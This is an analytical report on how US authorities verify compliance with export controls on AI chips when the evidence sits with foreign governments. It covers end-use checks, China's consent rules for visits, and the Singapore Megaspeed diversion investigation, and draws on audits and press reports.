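# Verifying export-control compliance when the evidence comes from partner governments

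## What has to be verified, and why another government holds the evidence

Export controls are a state's rules on who abroad may receive certain goods, software or technology. The United States applies them to "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses, and since October 2022 it has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices these exports. Its main concern is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that the terms of its export did not allow.

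Suppose a dealer ships a server with eight controlled chips to Singapore and declares that it is bound for a data centre in Malaysia. A year later, an official in Washington who wants to know where the server is has only the dealer's declaration. The dealer knows where it sent the server. Singapore's customs service may have a record of it arriving and leaving, Malaysia's has one if somebody declared it there, and the data centre's owner knows which servers are installed.

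US prosecutors allege that smugglers have exploited this gap. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes August 2025 charges against two Chinese nationals who allegedly used a California company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four more people over a Florida company that allegedly wrote fake contracts with end users in Malaysia and Thailand.

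### Place, user and use

Finding the server would not be enough to verify compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates three claims: where the item is, who has it, and what it is used for. Each can be true while the others are false. The server may be in the Malaysian data centre while its owner belongs, through shell companies, to a firm that is not allowed to have it. Or the location and the owner may both be permitted while engineers in China rent the server over the internet, a possibility at issue in the investigations of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Whether such rental breaks any rule depends on the licence and the customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access expressly under export control law, and BIS included limits on remote access in its licence terms for certain chips sold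 to China.

Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the next. A photograph of a serial number shows only where the item was on the day the photograph was taken. For model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, confirming the location of the original does not rule out theft, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

### US law abroad, and US officers abroad

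US law claims to govern US-origin items wherever they go ("the law follows the goods", in US government guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald). It covers re-export (shipment from one foreign country to another) and transfers between parties inside one foreign country. A Malaysian reseller who sends the server on to China without a required licence is liable under US regulations even if he has never been to the United States. BIS can impose a civil penalty on him by itself, but to put him on trial the Justice Department needs an indictment and then, usually, an extradition.

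Proving what he did is harder. Under international law, a state's officers may not exercise power on another state's territory without its consent, a rule the Permanent Court of International Justice laid down in the 1927 *Lotus* case. A BIS officer in Kuala Lumpur therefore cannot force open a warehouse, seize a ledger or compel a witness to talk. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps on-site inspections.

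### What the seller can see

The seller already has some of the evidence without help from a foreign government, and how much it has depends on how the chip was sold. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some chips directly to their users. Others go through server builders such as Supermicro and Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small, scattered resellers. In a direct sale, Nvidia knows the buyer and the delivery address. After a resale, it may know only the first buyer, and it is not liable for what a reseller does next unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Warning signs do create a duty to ask, and a seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answer.

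A server builder knows which machine it delivered to which address. It can also ask whether the buyer's site has enough power, cooling and floor space for the order, a check that Morrison Foerster recommends and that BIS raised in its May 2025 guidance. If the buyer later moves the machine, the builder may not find out until someone asks for a repair. Contracts can add audit rights and a duty to cooperate with government checks, but they bind only the buyer who signed them.

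A cloud company can verify the location of chips more easily than a chip seller can, because the chips stay in its own racks. It can log which account connected, when, and from which network address. But it has to take on trust who is behind the account, because an address in Kuala Lumpur may be a relay for a user in Shenzhen, and the customer may be a shell company. Payments sometimes reveal the real user. The complaint in the ALX case alleges that money came from firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, not from the listed end users. A seller has no way of its own to track a chip after resale except technical location checks, which Nvidia is developing.

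### The end-use check, step by step

BIS can also carry out an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm who has an exported item and what they use it for. It makes some checks before it grants a licence, but most are post-shipment verifications, made after delivery. The fullest public account of the procedure is in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

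Verification starts with choosing which shipments to check. Analysts in the United States search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, largely by hand and in spreadsheets. A senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) likened this to "finding a needle in a haystack". One analyst searched for transactions a year old, while another went back as far as five years. Most gave auditors no sign that they used the bureau's targeting guidelines.

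The analyst then notifies the foreign government, the company, or both, and the officer who will make the visit arranges it through the US embassy and the host's authorities. Meanwhile the analyst asks the exporter for the licence with its conditions, the export filing, the air waybill or bill of lading, the invoice, and a description of the product. The visit often couldn't happen without notice, but notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare and a reluctant host a chance to delay.

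At the site, the officer asks to see the item, takes photographs and collects documents. For chips, the obvious test is to compare serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors get an inventory in advance, pick chips at random, and match them against the numbers reported to BIS. The weak point is the inspector's list. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but those are running totals of past shipments, and its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a buyer to keep an inventory log. People can also move labels from one machine to another, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case. Even a rough count has some value, though, because something is wrong if a building could not hold the number of chips its owner supposedly received.

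The officer recommends a rating and a supervisor in the United States decides on it. "Favorable" means that the end user has the item and is using it in line with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a breach. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check because the company would not cooperate, the officer could not get inside, or nobody could find the firm or establish what had happened to the item. Of 676 checks that related mainly to Russia and Belarus, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the share that were not favorable, almost 20 percent, as proof that the checks work. The share suggests that the analysts were looking in sensible places, but they had picked these shipments for their risk, so it is not an estimate of diversion in general. In 94 of the 132 checks that were not favorable, BIS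 also failed to establish whether the end user was complying. The favorable ratings are open to doubt too. Of 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked supporting records in the bureau's system, and for seven the analysts could not produce even a trip report.

Finally, an unfavorable result should put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. An unverified result should also put them on the watch list, and it may put them on the Unverified List, the public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. Exporters dealing with a listed party cannot use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from it before shipping items that need no licence. The Entity List is more restrictive, because exports to parties on it need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major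 Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 142 additions to the Entity List in fiscal 2025.

Both lists are valuable because neither requires the host government's agreement. They penalize companies that cannot or will not show where a server went, which gives those companies a reason to cooperate. BIS has used the milder list sparingly. It listed nobody after the 29 unverified checks of fiscal 2022, and acted on 8 of the 65 in 2023. In one case, the company had not answered and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up. A list also names particular companies, and a new company is cheap to create. ALX's founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question.

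### How many visits BIS can make

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 people did that work, each made about 135 checks in the year. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that there were 25 enforcement officials overseas, but did not say that all of them were export control officers.

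Post-shipment verifications cover a tiny share of trade. In *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts to Combat...* (2026), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong over five years, against 9.3 million exports, or about seven per 100,000. BIS objected to the same kind of comparison in the Russia audit, fairly arguing that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction or carry no security risk. But BIS also declined the auditors' recommendation to work out how many checks would be enough, partly because the answer depends on where its officers can get access. Not every gap is due to foreign governments. Of the 642 verifications, 99 had stayed open in the bureau's system for months or years, and 23 of those had never taken place.

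More money is on the way, but the amount is not settled. According to Peters (2026), *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, export enforcement had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and $122 million in 2026. The administration wants $301 million for 2027, as part of a $450 million request for the whole bureau, up from $235 million. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that the bureau-wide request would pay for 40 more export control officers abroad. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would provide $414.2 million for the bureau, according to the committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. More officers could visit more sites, but only where the host government lets them in.

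### What partner governments send

For the rest, BIS depends on partner governments, which cooperate with the controlling state but decide for themselves what to inspect, share or allow on their territory. Their evidence comes in several forms, and the recipient has to check some far more than others.

| Form | What the recipient can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Whether dates, weights and parties match the US export filing, the carrier's papers and the next country's import records | Whether the crate held what the trader declared, and where it went after release |
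| Police findings | Whether they fit bank, company and shipping records that the recipient already has; later, whether they survive a trial | What the police did not look for, or left out |
| Formal assurances | The wording, the law behind it, and whether the host allows visits | Whether the host will keep its word |
| Physical samples | The analysis, which a second laboratory can repeat | Where the sample came from, unless the recipient's own people took it |
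| Interview records | Whether the account agrees with documents and other witnesses | How the witness would answer a further question, and whether someone coached or threatened him |
| Intelligence reports | Whether they fit other intelligence, and how reliable the service has been before | The source's access and motives, and whether a second report goes back to the same person |

A customs record can be authentic and still mislead, because it mostly repeats what a trader declared. In the case that US prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, the defendants allegedly put a fictitious brand on AI chips and described them as "adapters". A customs service that copied such a declaration would be recording a false statement, which an honest partner government could then pass on in good faith.

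### Mutual legal assistance and the third-party rule

What a government may do with foreign evidence depends on how it obtained it. Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. A US prosecutor who wants the Malaysian reseller's bank records sends a request through the Justice Department to the responsible authority in Malaysia, which checks it against Malaysian law and has its own police or courts collect the material. The evidence arrives in a form that a US court can accept, but the process often takes many months, and the partner may refuse if the request touches its security or other essential interests. Many treaties and national laws also require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This can obstruct export-control cases, because the partner may have no rule against re-exporting a chip that only the United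 States restricts. Prosecutors then need a local offence that fits the same facts, such as fraud or a false declaration. The partner also commonly limits use of the evidence to the case named in the request, so US officials may be unable to use a bank record obtained for one trial when deciding whether to put the company on the Entity List.

Intelligence can arrive in days, but it is subject to the third-party rule, a convention that the receiving government does not pass it on or approach its source without the consent of the government that supplied it. Services keep to the rule because their partners would otherwise stop sharing. The rule makes verification harder because the recipient often cannot question the person who made the claim, show the report to a court, or put it to the company it concerns. Two services may each pass on a story from the same informant, and a reader who doesn't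 know the source of either report will take the second as confirmation of the first. An intelligence officer in Washington may have read months ago that the server is in Shenzhen, while the BIS analyst who could act against the reseller is not free to use the report.

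## China: end-use visits that need the host ministry's consent

A BIS officer cannot inspect a server in Shenzhen unless China's Ministry of Commerce agrees to the visit and its timing. The ministry is part of the government that the controls target. To get more visits, the United States has offered more trade in return since 2004, and since October 2022 it has also penalized Chinese firms that BIS has not been able to inspect.

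### The 2004 understanding

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the earlier position in *Export Controls* (2004). China made US officers follow Chinese protocols and, according to the Commerce Department, capped the number of checks each year. Hong Kong and Russia, by contrast, did not ask for notice of checks, although some Russian state bodies wanted advance clearance. India had kept officers out of some sites, but in May 2003 it let them into every site they asked to see.

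In April 2004 the US and Chinese commerce ministries reached an "end-use visit understanding". The US government's summary of the meeting, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), mentions procedures for visits and a way to consult when problems arise. The understanding's text is classified, so its rules on escorts and permitted questions are not public. Most of what is known about it comes from a dispute over how to apply it, which GAO covered in a second report, *Export Controls* (2008).

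The US side asks the Chinese ministry for the visit. A shipment qualifies only if the Chinese buyer has obtained an End-User Statement from the ministry, which US rules required anyway for individually licensed exports above $50,000. Visits under the understanding are therefore tied to shipments the ministry already has on file. A smuggled server would have no such statement, and BIS would have to find out who had the server before it could name a site to visit.

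Under US guidelines, officers were to account for the whole shipment at the site and note evasive answers. But GAO pointed out that the officers could not conduct investigations during these visits.

The first results pleased US officials. In May 2004, Under Secretary of Commerce Kenneth Juster told a congressional subcommittee that the agreement had allowed more than 20 high-priority inspections, according to the State Department news service USINFO (2004). By October he was reporting that visits were on schedule, had met no "resistance" and had found no diversions, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). These results are weak evidence about Chinese buyers in general. The visits followed an agreed schedule, and a company that passed could expect more licensed exports, so it had good reason to have its equipment in place on the day.

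### How a visit can be delayed without being refused

In June 2007 the Commerce Department created the Validated End-User programme, which let pre-screened companies in China receive certain controlled goods without individual licences. In return, the companies had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. The department had not first agreed on the terms of those reviews with the Chinese government.

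Beijing objected, and in October 2007 the ministry prohibited Chinese entities from hosting foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. It also asked the US Commerce Department to stop approving companies until the two sides agreed on terms. A senior ministry official told GAO in March 2008 that reviews should follow the 2004 understanding or a new agreement. He objected to US officials dealing directly with companies on Chinese territory but left room for visits that went through the ministry.

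The Commerce Department replied that it had the access it needed, because the 2004 understanding covered all export-control inspections in China. It was negotiating a supplement only because End-User Statements were cumbersome for a programme meant to reduce paperwork. GAO disagreed and recommended suspending the programme in China until the terms were settled. By then, the department had asked to conduct one review under the 2004 understanding. According to the department, Chinese officials were receptive, but the two sides agreed to postpone the review while they negotiated.

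For more than 18 months after the programme began, the ministry was willing to discuss reviews but held them off. In early 2009, it accepted them on condition that they were arranged through it and took place under its supervision. China Business Review's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* reported these conditions and said that, as far as anyone could tell, no review had yet taken place. The report is also the clearest public evidence of who escorts whom on visits, although it covers only one programme.

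Juster had given the broader American answer to such objections in 2004, when he said that countries that allowed checks could expect more flexible licensing, while those that denied them or made them too difficult could not. On this view, China is free to keep US officers out, but the United States does not have to sell to it.

### Sixty days, and sixty more

By 2022 the problem had returned. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, referred to reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule checks in time. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced its controls on advanced chips, BIS set consequences for such delay. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum, "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks", which set two deadlines. The trade newsletter WTTL (2022) summarized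 them.

Suppose BIS asks on 1 February to visit a company in Wuhan. If the host government's inaction has prevented the visit by 2 April, 60 days later, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the company is listed that day and the government still does not cooperate, BIS can start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days, on 1 June. At each step, officials still decide whether to list the company. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, described the policy as "automatic consideration" for listing.

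The company need not have done anything wrong. BIS amended its regulations the same day to clarify that a company can pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control" (quoted in Paul Hastings' *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens*), such as a host government's sustained failure to cooperate with checks.

BIS also added 31 parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine, all of them in China. The 31 included Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large state-owned maker of memory chips. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second period began immediately for parties already on the list, so it ended on 6 December.

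Ten days after that date, BIS published *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). A separate rule that month, summarized in the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), dealt with one more Chinese firm. Together they had these results:

| Firms on the Unverified List | What BIS did in December 2022 | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 in China, 1 in Pakistan | Removed them | It had verified that they were legitimate |
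| 9 in Russia | Moved them to the Entity List | Their government had prevented timely checks |
| 1 in China | Moved it to the Entity List | Reasons unrelated to the prevention of a check |

The last firm appears to have been Yangtze Memory, which the law firm Wiley names among the new Entity List additions in *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022). BIS's press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), attributed the removals to "cooperation" and successful checks, though it counted 25 parties. So in the first round, Beijing's refusal did not lead BIS to move any Chinese firm to the Entity List, and the threat of listing seems to have been enough to secure cooperation.

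Annual figures support the same conclusion. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 84 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in each of fiscal 2020 and 2021, 62 in fiscal 2022, and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the memorandum. The pandemic explains some of the increase, since China closed its borders to most visitors in 2020 and ended quarantine for arrivals only in January 2023. But BIS had already cleared the 26 Chinese firms by then, within ten weeks of setting its deadlines, which easier travel does not easily explain. The annual figures are inexact because they count checks that BIS approved, including some that never took place. They also combine the mainland with Hong Kong, which did not require notice in 2003, so the number of mainland visits before the policy may have been very small.

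Russia reacted differently because it had less to lose. The Entity List restrictions on its nine firms covered every item under the regulations (Thompson Hine, *BIS Places More Russian Companies on Entity List*, 2022), but the United States had already cut off much of Russia's technology trade after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and letting inspectors in would have restored little of it. Chinese firms still bought a great deal from American suppliers, so the threat of a listing gave the United States leverage that a government loses when it restricts everything at once.

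### Why a penalized firm might get its government to open the door

Critics can object that the policy penalizes a company for something its government did. Under the ministry's 2007 order, a company in China that invites a US officer in without permission breaks Chinese rules. BIS can answer that an export licence is a judgement about risk, and that the risk is the same whether the company or the government blocked the visit. That is a reasonable ground for withholding goods, but readers of the Entity List should not treat the refusal as evidence that the company diverted anything.

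The policy makes refusals more informative. When the ministry blocks nearly every visit, a refusal is no evidence about the company. Under the policy, a refusal cuts a Chinese firm off from its US suppliers, so the ministry has a reason to admit officers wherever it expects them to find nothing wrong. It has much less reason to admit them to a company that would fail, because that company is likely to face restrictions either way. If both sides behave like this, honest firms get visited and cleared, and the firms that remain unvisited deserve suspicion.

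This reasoning works only if a dishonest firm would fail the visit. If it can pass, the ministry can admit inspectors there too and have the firm cleared. When BIS requests a visit, it also gives away to the ministry which company American analysts are interested in. And the ministry may refuse on principle or for secrecy unrelated to diversion, in which case the unvisited group will include honest firms.

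### What an announced visit can find

The 60-day deadline limits how long the host can delay, but it also allows up to two months between the request and any penalty. How much that helps a cheating company depends on the item. The company can't easily borrow a large chipmaking machine and install it in a clean room for a visit, but it could truck in a rack of servers and remove it after the officer leaves.

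It also matters whether the officer can judge how the item is being used. GAO reported that in February 2003 a team of engineers from the Commerce and Defense departments spent a day learning about the chip-making tools on one licence and how to tell whether a company was using them as the licence required. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. This is about as good as evidence from an announced visit gets, because the machines were hard to move and the engineers knew what a breach would look like.

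Most visits in those years were much less thorough, and not only in China. GAO reviewed 428 checks that the Commerce Department completed in eight countries of concern in fiscal 2000–2002. US officers rated 62 of them favorable although no agent had seen the item. They carried out 104 at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and rated 57 of those favorable. Nine of the 25 companies GAO interviewed in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia said the officers had not asked about licence conditions or tried to verify them. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics. Greater access would not have corrected these problems. The Commerce Department replied that GAO overestimated the role of these checks in ensuring compliance, but in its own guidance the department called them the first line of defence against illegal transfers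 after export.

For AI chips, a ministry escort matters less than the limits of what anyone can see in a server room. An officer can count machines with or without an escort, but he cannot see who is logged in. To check the remote-access limits in the 2026 licence terms, he would need account records, which a company can prepare before an announced visit.

### Where the visits stand

Visits to China and Hong Kong have stayed well above their level before the policy. In a June 2026 report covering the years to September 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 174 verifications in fiscal 2024, down from 238 but almost three times the figure for 2022. The office did not separate the mainland from Hong Kong or count the ministry's refusals. The "unverified" rating would not show refusals either, because it covers both uncooperative companies and closed sites.

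The auditors criticized BIS itself. The 23 checks that officers never made concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Another 76 stayed open past the bureau's own time limits, half of them for more than a year. As a result, analysts did not add the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to the internal watch list and opened no investigative lead in five cases. The bureau's case system sends no reminders, and managers learned of the backlog from the audit. BIS accepted the recommendations in May 2026 but rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also blamed the previous administration, although the audited period began in October 2019, during the first Trump term.

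One recommendation was for supervisors to confirm that analysts notify the officers responsible for the visits, which suggests that some requests never reached those officers. The 2022 deadlines run from the date BIS requests a visit. If BIS makes no request, the ministry has nothing to refuse and the company faces no penalty.

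## Singapore and the United States: the Megaspeed investigation

Singapore, unlike China, let US inspectors in. On 24 June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and questioned its chief executive. Singapore's police were already investigating the company. Seventeen months later, neither government had announced charges against Megaspeed or said where its servers had gone.

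Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025, its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg later called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the firm denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

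### What investigators suspect

There are doubts about where Megaspeed's chips are, who uses them and for what. Servers declared for Malaysia are suspected of having gone on to China. That would be smuggling in the ordinary sense, and Singapore's police have been trying to establish whether it happened.

The user's identity matters because, since 2023, US rules have required a licence to sell such chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. Megaspeed's origins and financing both raise the question of whether it has one. The Financial Times reported that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, provided finance through Megaspeed's Malaysian unit Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. A lender with a claim on the whole business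 has an interest in the servers, although the loan does not make Alibaba the owner. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* describes Megaspeed as one of many Southeast Asian firms that rent computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. BIS moved to stop this remote access only in November 2026, with a rule summarized by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Much of Megaspeed's work for Chinese clients before then may have been lawful, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and Chinese engineers used all of them.

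### Two governments' accounts of one investigation

Singapore published its account first, on 12 November 2026, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The US Commerce and Justice departments replied with a joint statement. They released it on 16 November, according to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026), and the Department of Justice (2026) posted it the next day.

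| Date | Singapore's account | US account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed after spotting suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Police and customs open their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed | |
| May 2025 | | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | On 24 June BIS makes a "voluntary" check, from which Singapore first learns of US interest in the firm; police interview Alice Huang the same day and impound her passport | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents, with Singapore's police, make the check and interview Alice Huang; the Justice Department then takes the lead |
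| 7 July 2025 | Police and prosecutors ask US officials for help in getting information from Supermicro | Not mentioned |
| From September 2025 | Police repeat the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, warn her, return her passport and bar her from coming back | Not mentioned |
| 23 November 2026 | | BIS files a rule that puts Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List |

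Both governments were under criticism when they published these accounts, Singapore for letting Alice Huang leave and the Commerce Department for not restricting Megaspeed. The US statement praises the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, by name. The accounts are most reliable where they agree. Both say that BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, that Singapore's police were involved and that Alice Huang answered questions.

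The US departments call the visit an "enforcement action", while the ministry stresses that it was voluntary. The ministry's description is more legally accurate, because BIS agents cannot compel anyone abroad. Singapore's police could compel people, and they used their powers that day to take Alice Huang's passport.

BIS had been investigating Megaspeed for at least five months, and possibly much longer, before Singapore knew it was doing so. BIS may have kept quiet to avoid a leak. But from February 2025 the two governments were examining the company separately, and Singapore's wider inquiry into server purchases was public by the end of that month. The US departments did not say when they learned that this inquiry included Megaspeed.

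They also did not say what the check found or how BIS rated it. The check may have revealed little about the servers. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation had bought the machines and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the machines never entered the Singapore market. An officer at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore could ask for documents and question the chief executive, but could not match serial numbers on machines in another country. Two decades earlier, GAO had found the same weakness in checks that US officers carried out at importers' offices.

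### What Singapore could prosecute

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police can investigate false statements made in Singapore. If a local company orders servers from Dell and declares itself the end user while intending to pass them to someone else, it may have committed fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company broke US law, or even that the servers reached China.

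Singapore brought its first such charges on 27 February 2025, against three men, in a case involving servers worth about US$390 million. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies over server purchases, according to the ministry. Outlook India reported that prosecutors allege the accused falsely named Singapore firms as the end users of equipment from suppliers including Dell and Supermicro. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that an executive had been charged over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. The ministry's count stops in July, so this person may or may not be one of the four.

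If a buyer claims that a server will stay in Singapore, a Malaysian delivery note is enough to contradict that claim. Megaspeed is a harder case because police were investigating whether servers had moved on from Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To prove that, they needed to know what the buyer had told the supplier and where the servers had finally gone. The supplier's records were largely in the United States, and the evidence of destination was in Malaysia or beyond. The ministry said that police could not rely on the companies' declarations alone and had asked the United States and the destination countries for information.

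Supermicro, the US server builder, gave the Singapore police "limited cooperation". It has an office in Singapore, but the police evidently could not get what they needed there, so they turned to the US authorities. By November 2026, sixteen months after the first request, Singapore said it had received limited information or assistance about the company.

Washington has not publicly disputed this. When The Straits Times asked US agencies about the complaint for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department referred the newspaper to its March 2026 announcement of charges against Supermicro's co-founder and two others. Those charges may be part of the explanation, since prosecutors preparing a case against people at a company have reasons not to share evidence about it, and US law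 restricts what they can disclose from a grand jury. This is a guess about motive, and Singapore's account of the requests, though specific about dates and agencies, remains one-sided.

### A suspect leaves Singapore

In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the possible false declarations. The finding does not clear Megaspeed, because it concerned one person and statements made in Singapore, and the police reached it without the supplier information they had asked for. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

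The police concluded that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed. The ministry describes her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers at the time of the inquiry. But The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that she was a director and managing director only from March to November 2023. If the company register shows those dates, an official who searched it in 2025 to see who was behind the firm would not have found her among the current directors.

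Police held her passport for eight months before returning it on 26 February 2026, and she left the same day. The ministry did not say whether it had told Washington beforehand. US prosecutors could have sought her extradition during those eight months if they had been ready to charge her and if the treaty covered the offence. They announced no charge, and their joint statement in November 2026 still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". According to Gulf News, Bloomberg has reported since she left that she is in China with Beijing's knowledge, which would put her beyond the reach of both investigations.

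Unlike Singapore, the United States had legal power over Nvidia and Supermicro. But sales records trace servers only as far as the buyer, or the buyer's first declared destination. To convict anyone, US prosecutors would have to show that particular servers went somewhere that required a licence, and that the accused knew it. The people who could explain this, and the warehouse and transport records, were outside the United States. Each government could therefore compel some of the witnesses it needed, but not enough of them.

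### Nvidia's own inspections

Nvidia could also send people to look at the chips, with the customer's permission. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list in June 2025. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had become suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers during a site visit, as CNA reported from the hearing on 3 December 2026.

Yet in November 2025, five months after the listing, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on this at the hearing, he replied that, based on the company's investigations at the time, "we did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also said he had learned of the "no sell" decision some time after Teter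 made it, but could not remember when.

Unless Nvidia saw the missing servers before that interview, it claimed more than its evidence supported. BIS would have rated a visit that left servers unseen as "unverified". Nvidia appears to have stopped sales because of the refusal, while publicly describing the overall result as favorable. Warren went further in her opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She accused Huang of lying when he claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and said that some had reportedly turned up in a data centre project in Shanghai.

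He is more careful in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), where he says that, as far as he believes, Nvidia sold no restricted chips to buyers it thought were sending them on to China or were about to. This claim is about what Nvidia believed when it sold the chips, and so about the "knowledge" on which its liability depends, but it leaves open where the chips went. At the hearing he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*, though he did not attribute this to Megaspeed.

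After Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a closed interview to two House committees on 2 December, lawmakers said that he had contradicted chief executive Jensen Huang and left them unsure how rigorous the company's compliance had been, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Teter believes that Huang withheld information from him, according to the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The summary is partisan and selective, but if Teter is right, he decided whether to sell to Megaspeed without all the information Nvidia held.

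It is also unclear whether Nvidia chips continued to reach Megaspeed after June 2025. The US departments reported the "no sell" decision but did not say whether deliveries stopped. A "no sell" list binds Nvidia, but it does not by itself prevent a server builder or reseller from delivering machines it already has, and BIS had not yet prohibited such sales. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (Chuah, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. That is consistent with a halt in June, but the records behind the report may end there. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion import total runs to November 2025 but does not show how much arrived after June.

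### 240,000 chips and a promised inventory

The largest figure in the affair comes from the news site The Information, which alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. It linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. According to Outlook India, Reuters could not independently verify the allegation.

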